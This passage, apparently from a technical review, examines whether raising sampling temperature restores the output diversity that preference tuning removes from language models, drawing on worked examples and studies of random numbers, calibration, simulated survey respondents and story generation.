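| 2 | 25% | 24.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 12% | 14.9% | 5% |
| 4 | 7% | 10.4% | 5% |
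| 5 | 4% | 7.2% | 25% |
| 6 | 2% | 4.5% | 30% |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At about $T = 1.5$, the effective number of outcomes matches the target's, but the last outcome has a probability of 4.5% instead of 30%. Turning the model's distribution into the target would require moving 49% of the probability to different outcomes at $T = 1$, and 43% at $T = 1.5$. A uniform distribution would require moving only 35%, so it is closer to the target even though its effective number, 6, is wrong.

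Adjusting temperature can match the target exactly only if the target is proportional to some power of the model's distribution, which is the pure sharpening case again. This condition is hard to meet because temperature is a single number, while a distribution over six outcomes has five probabilities that can vary independently.

### Why ordinary samplers behave differently

Ordinary samplers apply temperature one token at a time, because they can't normally compute the probabilities of all complete answers. Token-by-token and whole-sequence temperature are identical when every answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, and Slocum and colleagues describe ordinary temperature as effective at correcting lost diversity there. For longer answers they usually differ:

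$$\text{whole-sequence:}\;\; \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{Z} \qquad\qquad \text{token-by-token:}\;\; \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Whole-sequence and token-by-token temperature give each answer the same numerator but normalize it differently. Whole-sequence temperature divides every numerator by one constant, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Token-by-token temperature normalizes at every step, dividing by a series of normalizers, $Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}$, which depend on the text so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions coincide only if the product of these normalizers is the same for every answer.

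Token-by-token temperature divides by a normalizer at each step. Above $T = 1$, the normalizer equals 1 when the next token is certain and grows with the number of plausible options, so the method divides an answer's probability by more when many of its tokens had plausible alternatives. Compared with whole-sequence temperature, it therefore favours answers whose wording is nearly fixed once they begin.

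Skobelev and colleagues give an example in which raising the token-by-token temperature lowers diversity. A model stops immediately with probability 0.4 and continues with probability 0.6. If it continues, it chooses evenly among 100 endings. The collision probability, the chance that two samples are identical, is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 \times 0.01 = 0.1636$. Raising the temperature moves the first choice towards 50–50 but doesn't affect the choice among endings, which were already equally likely. The collision probability therefore rises towards 0.2525.

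| Temperature | Immediate stop, token-by-token | Effective number, token-by-token | Immediate stop, whole-sequence | Effective number, whole-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.1 | 40% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 45% | 4.9 | 7.5% | 70 |
| Limit as T grows | 50% | 4.0 | 1% | 101 |

Whole-sequence temperature does the opposite because it evens out 101 complete answers, 100 of which begin by continuing. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that sampling from the whole-sequence distribution one token at a time requires multiplying each candidate token's weight by a sum over everything that could follow it. The ordinary sampler leaves this sum out. In this example at $T = 2$, the sum is 1 for stopping and 10 for continuing. Token-by-token temperature is exact if the sum is the same for all candidates, and a close approximation if it varies little.

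A real model could have this problem wherever one opening leads to a stock reply, perhaps a refusal, and another leads to many different replies. Skobelev and colleagues also cite Arnold and colleagues (2024), who found a related anomaly in language models, where raising the token-by-token temperature can make the answers more probable on average under the original model. This is impossible with whole-sequence temperature.

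Raising token-by-token temperature can also change the order of complete answers, as Slocum and colleagues point out. Suppose a model recommends Boston 40% of the time and otherwise begins with "San", followed by "Diego" 80% of the time and "Antonio" 20%. San Diego is then the most common answer, at 48%. At a temperature of 2, Boston leads with 45% to San Diego's 37%, because Boston gains probability at its only uncertain step and San Diego loses it at two. Applying the same temperature to whole sequences would keep San Diego ahead, at 41% to 38%. The token-by-token change depends on where the wording branches, so there is no reason to expect it to restore the base model's order.

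Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, describe the difference between whole-sequence and token-by-token temperature as an extra term in what the sampler optimizes. Whole-sequence temperature produces the distribution that maximizes entropy plus $1/T$ times the average log-probability. Token-by-token temperature maximizes the same sum minus the average of $\sum_t \log Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the normalizing constant at token $t$. Above $T = 1$, this term penalizes sequences that pass through positions where many next tokens are plausible, which works against the goal of increasing variety.

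Even a small distortion per token compounds over a long answer. If the normalizers shifted the ratio between two answers' probabilities by 6% at each token, always in the same direction, the ratio would be off by a factor of about 340 after 100 tokens.

Some work on the mismatch concerns low temperatures, because researchers want to sharpen models for reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that sharpening whole sequences favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while sharpening token by token favours tokens with many unlikely ones. In an example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and planning with probability 0.4. At a token-by-token temperature of 0.25, it guesses 84% of the time. But if planning led to one certain answer and guessing split evenly among ten, the model would plan more than 99% of the time with the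 same temperature applied to whole sequences.

A distortion doesn't necessarily make the text worse. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) used the Pythia models to compare ordinary top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) and top-p sampling with versions that normalize over whole answers. The whole-answer versions did worse in most configurations. The experiments tested truncation rather than temperature, so they don't show whether normalizing step by step helps or hurts at high temperature.

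The mismatch is a serious problem for undoing preference tuning because it removes the guarantee in the favourable case. Suppose the base model is the one that stops or continues, and tuning sharpens its distribution over complete answers with $\gamma = 2$. The tuned model then stops immediately 97.8% of the time. A whole-sequence temperature of 2 restores the original 40% exactly, but a token-by-token temperature of 2 lowers the figure only to 87%. The effective number of answers rises from 1.05 to 1.3, compared with 6.1 in the base model. Raising the token-by-token temperature further can't restore the 40%, because stopping is now the more likely first token and temperature can't bring its probability below 50%.

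*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that exact whole-sequence temperature sampling is intractable because the normalizer sums over every possible text. Above $T = 1$, that sum may be infinite unless length is limited. The paper approximates this sampling by drawing a pool of answers with ordinary temperature and reweighting them. Slocum and colleagues instead use Soft Preference Learning, a training objective whose optimum is the DPO model with whole-sequence temperature applied.

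The paper on diverse sampling also states that whole-sequence temperature tends to preserve coherence, but that can't hold for every model at high temperatures. Suppose 99 good answers have a probability of 1% each and a million garbled answers share the remaining 1% equally. At a whole-sequence temperature of 2, the garbled answers have a combined probability of 91%. In the paper's figures, the version that samples from the reweighted pool uses whole-sequence temperatures between 0.43 and 1.22, mostly too low to test this.

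## Tests where the right distribution is known

When someone asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, each of the eleven numbers should come up one time in eleven. A test like this avoids the argument over how much of a base model's variety is worth restoring. It also favours raising the temperature, because the correct distribution is uniform and a higher temperature moves all the numbers towards equal probability, though it never changes which number is most likely.

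### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base model with four tuned versions. Tulu-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO also had preference tuning, and Tulu-Full had both plus reinforcement learning. The fourth, Llama-Instruct, is Meta's chat model. They gave each model the instruction "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)" in separate requests until it had produced 1,500 valid answers.

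All the tuned models favoured 7, which people also tend to pick when asked for a random number. Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. West and Potts measured the distance from uniform with the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The tuned models' values were roughly ten or more times the base model's, and Tulu-SFT was the closest to uniform among them. The larger models were further from uniform than the smaller ones, including among the base models.

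The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, though only slightly, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. That looks like sharpening, which a higher temperature should be best at reversing.

In an appendix, West and Potts tested whether raising the temperature makes the tuned models' answers as uniform as the base model's. They sampled the 8-billion-parameter models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. For each tuned version, they used the lowest temperature at which the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. In many cases the entropy at that temperature was much higher than the base model's, but the valid answers of all four tuned versions were still further from uniform. West and Potts concluded that the extra entropy came mostly from probability moving onto tokens that are not valid answers.

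To see how this can happen, suppose a tuned model answers 7 with probability 90%, splits 9.99% evenly among the other ten numbers, and leaves 0.01% for 100,000 tokens that aren't valid answers.

| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 62.3% | 18.6% |
| Other ten numbers together | 10% | 31.0% | 19.6% |
| Invalid tokens together | 0.01% | 6.7% | 61.9% |
| Share of 7 among valid answers | 90% | 66.8% | 48.7% |
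| Entropy | 0.56 | 2.32 | 8.50 |

A uniform choice among eleven numbers has an entropy of 2.40. At T = 1.5 the model's entropy is nearly that high, but two thirds of its valid answers are still 7. Invalid tokens hold less than 7% of the probability but supply about 40% of the entropy, because even a small probability adds a lot of entropy when it is spread over a huge number of tokens. The model's entropy can therefore match that of a uniform choice long before the numbers are equally likely. At T = 2 the numbers are more even, but most of the samples are useless.

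The entropy-matching test was fairly coarse. It covered only the smaller models, changed the temperature in steps of 0.5 and examined only the first token after the prompt. The large steps should have helped the tuned models, though, since any temperature above the match makes the probabilities of the valid numbers more even. Someone who can recognise invalid answers could also keep raising the temperature and discard them. For single numbers this would probably work, but more samples would be wasted as the temperature rose.

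West and Potts also asked for ten random numbers in one answer. This made the overall frequencies much more even, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four tuned models were more even than the base model, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23 against the base model's 29. But the tuned models' even frequencies came from avoiding repeats rather than from choosing randomly. Their most common sequence type had no repeated number, which happens in only about one in 650 random sequences. The base model most often produced three repeats, as a random source does. Most of the tuned models also favoured particular numbers at particular positions.

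Tuning made the models easier to beat in games that reward unpredictable play. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see the probabilities of their next move and played the best reply to the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and the tuned versions lost between 21 and 50 more. In a hiding game where perfect play wins 71 more rounds per hundred than it loses, the base model finished 51 ahead, Tulu-SFT finished 6 ahead, and the other three tuned models finished at least 30 behind. All the games used T = 1, so they measure how much unpredictability tuning removed but not how much a higher temperature would restore.

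People compared four-line poems by the large base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full on four topics, with five poems per model on each. One of the base model's poems was rated most original on every topic, but none was ever rated most pleasant. On overall preference, the base model won on one topic, and its median poem ranked between tenth and eleventh of fifteen. This suggests that some people prefer more predictable writing, though four topics is a small sample.

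### Other distributions, and a wider range of temperatures

Most distributions aren't uniform, and a model can get these wrong in ways that flattening its output won't fix. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked twelve released chat models for single random numbers from named distributions, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families and had between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. They were tested on 36 prompts at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, normally with 1,000 samples per prompt.

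For most of the models, the share of valid answers barely changed up to T = 1.5 and then fell sharply. Qwen3-4B, for example, gave 92.9% valid answers at T = 1 and 91.9% at T = 1.5. At T = 3 no model gave more than 30% valid answers, and at T = 5 almost no answers were valid.

The gain in accuracy was modest. Baldelli and colleagues measured error with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's numbers would have to move to match the target distribution. They divided it by the width of the target's middle 90%. For Qwen3-14B, the error fell from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3, where most of its output was invalid. Some other models got much worse because they produced a few enormous numbers. Even at T = 1, GPT-OSS-20B once answered with a number around 10³¹ for a distribution with a mean of 1. A long number takes several tokens, and a higher temperature presumably makes the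 model more likely to keep adding digits.

As a comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on synthetic requests for random numbers. Sampled at T = 1, the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B had errors of 0.097 and 0.116 on types of distribution that they hadn't seen in training. The network can therefore produce much better random numbers than any temperature gets out of it. (The training had side effects. GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 62% to 2%, though Qwen3-14B's rose slightly.)

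To favor temperature in the comparison, Baldelli and colleagues then used the temperature that had given the lowest error on each prompt, and ignored how many answers were invalid. The original models still did worse than both fine-tuned versions in ten of twelve cases, and the two exceptions were the smallest Qwen and Gemma models. If the only problem had been too little spread, choosing a temperature for each prompt should have brought the original models much closer to the right distribution. Temperature doesn't affect which digits are most likely, so it can't correct a model that gives the wrong digits the highest probability.

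### Simulated people

Some social scientists want to use language models in place of human participants. For that use, the right distribution is the distribution of real people's answers. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared two ways of simulating a population with one model. One was to raise the temperature from its default, between 0.7 and 1.0, to 1.5 or 2.0. The other was to put different text before each question: a persona with details such as age, home town and job, an unrelated passage, or an unrelated passage with its words scrambled.

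The researchers used five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had been through preference tuning, or an extra round of it. The other was usually an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the later stage of training.

In the first task, 150 simulated participants each gave two colours for words such as "chalk" and "obligation". The diversity score compares the variation between a participant's two answers with the variation between participants. Real people scored 15.8, and no model came close. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.29 for changing the prompt and 0.09 for raising the temperature. Both are very small compared with the human score, assuming they are in the same units. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5.

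The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each thing. For people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Changing the prompt raised the models' estimate by 0.019, while raising the temperature lowered it by 0.018. Some high temperature settings left too few valid answers to analyse.

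The experiment's design partly explains why temperature did poorly. Without a persona, every simulated participant is another draw from the same distribution. Raising the temperature widens that distribution for all of them, so it can't create one participant who reliably thinks of "obligation" as grey and another who reliably thinks of it as red. Giving each participant different text could create such differences. But the unrelated and scrambled passages added more diversity than the personas did, so most of the gain from prompting may also be noise.

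Survey answers are a simpler target because researchers can compare their spread directly on each question. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3, a small instruction-tuned model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey, with prompts telling it to answer as a German, a conservative or a member of one of eight other groups. They also tested OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group.

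| Temperature | Phi-3 with personas: distance from people | Phi-3 with personas: variance | OpinionGPT: distance from people | OpinionGPT: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

Variance here runs from 0, when every answer is the same, to 0.25, when answers split evenly between the two ends of the scale. A higher temperature brought both models' answers closer to people's on average. OpinionGPT's answers were often more varied than people's, so the rise in its variance was not in itself an improvement. The persona-prompted model's answers were still less varied than people's at the highest temperature tested. Williams and colleagues describe this as holding even at high temperatures, but they tested none above 1.0, so the result provides little evidence about flattening a model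 beyond its ordinary distribution.

Invalid replies also rose, most sharply for OpinionGPT. At T = 0.9, they made up 5% to 6% of the persona-prompted model's answers and 6% to 14% of OpinionGPT's, compared with less than 3% for real respondents. At that temperature, the persona-prompted model still gave the same answer all 500 times on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group.

Phi-3 also differs from people in ways other than a lack of spread. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answer by about a fifth of the scale. The researchers also checked whether opinions correlated across groups as they do among people. The correlation patterns in two random halves of the human data agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999, but agreement between the persona-prompted model and people was 0.158. OpinionGPT was closer to people on individual questions but reached only 0.090 on this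 measure. There is no reason to expect that adding independent randomness to each answer would produce the human patterns.

### A base model that has the same problem

Temperature also works poorly on an untuned model, so tuning may not fully explain the results so far. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared open models with their training text. Their temperature experiment used OLMo-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters.

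The test used short openings from the training data, three tokens long in the main experiments, and compared the real next two tokens with the model's. Diversity was measured with a version of the Vendi score that excludes variety due to the openings. With 20,000 samples, the real continuations scored 339 and the model's scored 297 under ordinary sampling, so the base model was already somewhat less diverse than its data before any tuning. A newer OLMo model with 7 billion parameters also had a gap, of 12%.

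A temperature of about 1.9 raised OLMo-1B's entropy to that of the data. At that temperature, 93.0% of the generated probability fell within the range of the real continuations. Wu and Farnia's method, which draws ten continuations and reweights them to raise their entropy, kept 97.9% within the range. They don't report the figure for plain sampling at T = 1, but the reweighted samples presumably came from plain sampling, so the higher temperature probably caused most of the 7% that fell outside the range.

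The high-temperature text was also harder for a separate language model to predict than the real text was, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94 against 4.68. Wu and Farnia count lower as better and report their own reweighting method's 3.71 as an improvement. But if the aim is to match the data, the reweighted text does worse, because it is too predictable by 0.97 while the high-temperature text is too unpredictable by only 0.26. The precision result is better evidence against temperature than the likelihood result.

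Some of the damage from a high temperature is unrelated to preference tuning, because flattening the next-token distribution makes bad continuations more likely in any language model.

### Multiple-choice questions, where one temperature can work

The best evidence in favour of temperature comes from work on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated, but that the same temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed this on several separate evaluations.

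Suppose that on questions with two options, the tuned model gives its chosen answer a probability of 99% but is right only 86% of the time. The log-odds of 99% are about 4.6. A temperature of 2.5 divides them by 2.5, giving 1.84, or a probability of 86%. The chosen answer stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its probability now matches that accuracy.

A single temperature worked across tasks, which suggests that tuning had acted much like sharpening on these questions. The paper also mentions that, on gender bias, RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model sampled at a lower temperature. But it calls the calibration test a quick experiment and warns that more intensive RL training might distort a model in ways that temperature can't repair.

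Temperature works well on multiple-choice tests, partly because the tester can take the probabilities of the listed options and rescale them to add up to one, which excludes invalid tokens at any temperature. In the invented example with the number 7, excluding them would make T = 5 usable, and the share of 7 would fall to 20%, not far from the ideal 9%. Each option is also a single token, so token-by-token and whole-sequence temperature give the same result. Finally, calibration only requires confidence to be right on average over many questions, and adjusting a single number, the temperature, is often enough to correct an average.

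Later work supports the repair but shows that the right temperature varies. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. They trained a small add-on to predict a temperature for every token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which covers decisions with fixed options, fits separate temperatures for multiple-choice, yes-or-no and rating questions. This raised the scores of two overconfident Gemma 4 models by 6.7 and 10.0 points. But temperatures fitted on one set of questions did not always work on another, and the developers eventually ruled out temperatures below 1.

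Matching a whole distribution of answers is harder than matching average confidence, even with fixed options. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a Llama model's answers were on average 0.22 away from the target distributions, again in Wasserstein distance. The best single temperature reduced this to 0.17, and the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, half the original error. Finding those temperatures required knowing the target distributions in advance. Fine-tuning did almost as well, with an error of 0.13 on questions the model had not seen in training.

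Raising the temperature also doesn't fix how a model expresses its confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested models that favored confident phrases over hedged ones, and they still did at the maximum temperature. This preference probably comes from the reward used in training. One public reward model gave confident phrases an average score of 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9, although plain answers with neither scored highest, at 4.0. If training has made the confident wording more likely than the hedged one, no temperature can reverse that.

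## Temperature sweeps on stories, ideas and open questions

A higher temperature usually makes a tuned model's stories and ideas more varied, but the reported gains range from more than threefold to almost nothing. These results come from temperature sweeps, in which researchers sample the same prompts at several temperatures and compare how much the answers differ. Stories and ideas have no correct distribution, so the natural reference is the base model. The main sweeps didn't include one, so they show how much temperature changes a tuned model's variety but not how much of the variety lost in tuning it restores.

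### Starting close to zero

The largest gains come from a sweep that began at T = 0.1. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example answers and then made four preference-tuned versions of it, using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO combines fine-tuning and preference tuning in one objective without a KL penalty.

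The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and combined three diversity measures: embedding distance, the corrected n-gram score and a classifier that checks whether one answer implies another. On prompts like those in the training data, the fine-tuned model's diversity rose from 0.135 at T = 0.1 to 0.469 at T = 1. The preference-tuned versions started between 0.141 and 0.162 and ended between 0.459 and 0.485. The researchers saw no decline in factual accuracy.

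Janiak and colleagues conclude that adjusting the temperature can largely offset the effect of preference tuning on diversity, but their data don't really test this. Their sweep runs from T = 0.1, where a model almost always picks its top token, to ordinary sampling, so it leaves out the higher temperatures that the proposed remedy would use. The fine-tuned model also gained about as much diversity as the others, so raising the temperature didn't close a gap between them.

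At T = 1, preference tuning had reduced diversity little, except with KTO. Average embedding distance was 0.258 for the fine-tuned model, 0.246 after DPO and 0.216 after KTO, while the PPO and ORPO versions were slightly above the fine-tuned one. KTO's loss was about a sixth, and the sweep stopped at too low a temperature to show whether raising it further would reverse that loss.

### Above T = 1

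A sweep that starts at T = 1 is a better test, because the baseline is then the tuned model's own distribution. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, compared T = 1 with T = 1.5 for the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used min-p sampling throughout, excluding tokens with less than 10% of the top token's probability. One test had 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park in the United States. They drew 128 answers to each question and measured coverage, the share of the listed correct answers that came up at least once.

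The researchers also tried changing the models themselves. A language model is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. They replaced one block of layers in each tuned model with the same layers from its base model. To choose the block, they tested every possible one by asking for a random digit or letter. Among the blocks that kept at least 90% of the tuned model's score for valid answers, they chose the one whose answers were spread most evenly. In Llama, that block was six layers long.

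| Coverage of correct answers | Tuned, T = 1 | Tuned, T = 1.5 | With base layers, T = 1 | With base layers, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 33% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 12% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 17% | 31% | 51% |

Raising the temperature to T = 1.5 alone increased coverage by 43% to 74%, and at least 98% of the answers were still correct. Restoring some base layers at T = 1 increased coverage more in every model, so the tuned models at T = 1.5 were still missing many correct answers that this change made easy to sample.

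Raising the temperature also helped the hybrids more, adding 16 to 20 percentage points, compared with 4 to 13 for the tuned models. This fits the formula for the effective number of answers, since the tuned models start out more concentrated.

Stories changed less. With 32 stories for each of 100 prompts, average embedding distance rose from 0.274 to 0.314 for the tuned Llama and from 0.294 to 0.317 for the tuned Gemma. The hybrids reached 0.366 and 0.364 at T = 1. In the paper's examples, the tuned Llama repeatedly begins stories with a curious, adventurous girl named Luna who lives in a small village or town.

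A language-model judge rated the tuned models' stories somewhat higher at T = 1.5 than at T = 1, so the extra variety did not reduce quality by that measure. The researchers did not score the base models separately or test temperatures above 1.5, so the tuned models might have gained more variety at higher temperatures.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested higher temperatures, sampling Qwen3-8B at six settings from 0.2 to 2.0. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They again did not test a base model. They drew 15 answers to each open-ended question and counted the distinct ones with the classifier from *NoveltyBench*. The number of distinct answers rose with temperature.

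The researchers compared this with having the model reason in a different language for each answer but always answer in English. They inserted a short opening phrase in the chosen language, and the model usually continued reasoning in it. Mixing languages at T = 1 gave about as many distinct answers as English reasoning at T = 2.

On the *NoveltyBench* questions at T = 0.6, English reasoning gave about 4.3 distinct answers out of 15, and mixed languages gave about 6.6. The mixed-language count also grew with temperature. If the sweep used the same questions, that comparison implies that English reasoning at T = 2 gave roughly 6.6 distinct answers or more. This is an increase of at least half, though it took more than a threefold rise in temperature.

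A smaller rise in temperature had much less effect. Xu and Zhang also asked models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and scored the entropy of the chosen options from 0 to 100. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 changed the score from 40.0 to 39.0 for Qwen3-8B, from 31.6 to 32.7 for the 14-billion-parameter version and from 40.1 to 43.6 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The score for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason rose more, from 52.3 to 60.1. Mixing languages added between 10 and 21 points for all four models.

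These scores show only which method spreads the answers more, since higher entropy doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the distribution of people's answers. Temperature may have had little effect here because the written reasoning nearly settles the answer before the model gives it. Random changes in the reasoning's wording would then matter only if they changed its conclusion.

### Lists of unrelated words

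Temperature made the least difference in a word task used in creativity research. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) asked 15 tuned models, and no base models, to list ten nouns as different from each other as possible but all associated with a cue word, such as "unity". They sampled at T = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 where they could. The novelty score is the average embedding distance between the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100.

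Novelty stayed nearly flat for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. It rose more for several smaller models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that post-training may have narrowed what the larger models can produce. They call the evidence correlational, since the models also differ in architecture and training data.

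Some of the flatness may come from the sampling settings. Anthropic's interface didn't accept temperatures above 1, so Claude 3 Opus was tested only from 0.5 to 1. The Llama models ran with top-p at 70%, which can cancel the effect of a higher temperature. Suppose one word has a probability of 95% at T = 1 and the only alternative has 5%. At T = 1.5 the first word still has 88%, so top-p removes the alternative at both temperatures and the output doesn't change.

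Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B's novelty rose under the same settings, although the researchers couldn't extract usable answers from it at T = 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most convincing example of novelty staying flat, since its top-p setting was looser, at 95%.

The larger problem is that this score measures the spread within a single list, so the flat scores are little evidence of whether repeated answers differ from one another. A model could score highly by returning the same ten well-separated words every time, or give a new list at each attempt and keep the same score. The prompt also asks for words that are as different as possible, so a capable model may already be close to its best at a low temperature. In a version of the task without cue words, temperature raised novelty in some model families and lowered it in others, and no family beat nouns drawn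 at random from a dictionary.

The trade-off between novelty and relevance to the cue also seemed to become stricter at higher temperatures. Nakajima and colleagues connect this with *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024), which they cite for the finding that temperature has opposite relationships with novelty and appropriateness.

### The chat template

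The prompt's format can limit temperature's effect. Developers train chat models with a template of special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction, using the same model weights for both. They tested five tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, at T = 1 with top-p at 90%.

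On one set of short stories, dropping the template doubled the average embedding distance for Llama 3, from 0.19 to 0.38, and increased it slightly more for Qwen2.5. The gain was smaller on WritingPrompts, where Llama 3's average distance rose from 0.33 to 0.42. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the answers with the template were overwhelmingly about science.

When Yun and colleagues then raised the temperature, diversity increased in both formats, but much less with the template. Next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens was also lower with the template. The template probably strongly cues the style the model learned in tuning, which leaves narrower distributions for temperature to flatten. Plain-text labels such as "User" and "Assistant" had a similar but weaker effect. On WritingPrompts, asking for creativity inside the template raised a smaller Llama model's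 score only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare instruction.

In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, dropping the template cut accuracy on school maths problems from 39% to 24%, and a reward model gave higher scores to the answers written with the template. Some of the extra variety may therefore be text that doesn't fulfil the request. The same problem inflates base models' diversity scores, though the paper doesn't report any for a base model. But the weights are identical in both formats, so tuning can't have erased all of the variety that reappears without the template.

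### Repetition within one model

The widely discussed claim that changes to sampling don't fix repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a large collection of open-ended requests from real users and compared answers from more than 70 models. At T = 1 with top-p at 90%, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Switching to min-p slightly reduced extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. The paper concludes that more general solutions have to come from training.

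Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the similarity in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* but dispute what it means. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors at T = 1, and answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. They also selected pairs of the original answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

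Two answers can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea. But same-prompt pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so the repetition is real, but the raw scores overstate it. Schaeffer and colleagues had no base models or human answers for comparison. They collected a few supposedly human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

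The min-p result is also weak evidence against raising the temperature. Min-p only removes tokens, so any extra variety must come from the temperature used with it. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that min-p showed no advantage over ordinary samplers on diversity in reanalysed human ratings.

Their own experiment changed the prompt rather than the temperature. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of dimensions over which each model's answers spread in embedding space rose from 17.4 to 28.9. But the effective number of ideas, as labelled by another language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. A temperature sweep could have the same result, because embeddings can move apart when wording and style vary more, even if the number of ideas stays about the same.

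### Why added noise can leave the idea unchanged

Most tokens in a story affect only its wording, but a few determine what happens. Suppose that at T = 1 an early token makes the story about a lighthouse keeper 98% of the time and about something else 2% of the time. The keeper still appears 93% of the time at T = 1.5 and 87.5% at T = 2. A hundred other tokens have several reasonable options each, so two stories almost never share a whole paragraph, even though most of them tell the same story.

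Even when a random token does push the text off its usual course, later tokens can bring it back. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, showed this by having the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B each continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times at T = 1. When he mapped the embeddings of the continuations, the base model's were scattered, while the chat model's formed four distinct clusters.

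Mohammadi then took one of the chat model's usual answers, changed "was" to "was not" at the start of a later statement and let the model continue. The first few tokens had low probabilities because they had to fit the "not". The continuation then returned to one of the usual accounts, and the probabilities rose again. Citing Janus's post, Mohammadi compares these accounts to attractors, the states to which a physical system returns after a small disturbance. He saw no similar attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, and argues that the tuned model is therefore not just the base model at a lower temperature.

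A small calculation shows how much these returns can weaken the effect of temperature. Let $a$ be the probability that a sentence leaves the usual account and $b$ the probability that a later sentence returns to it. In a long text, the share of sentences away from the usual account is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose that each choice depends on a single token, and that $a$ is 2% and $b$ is 80% at T = 1. At T = 2, $a$ rises to 12.5% and $b$ falls to 67%.

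| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
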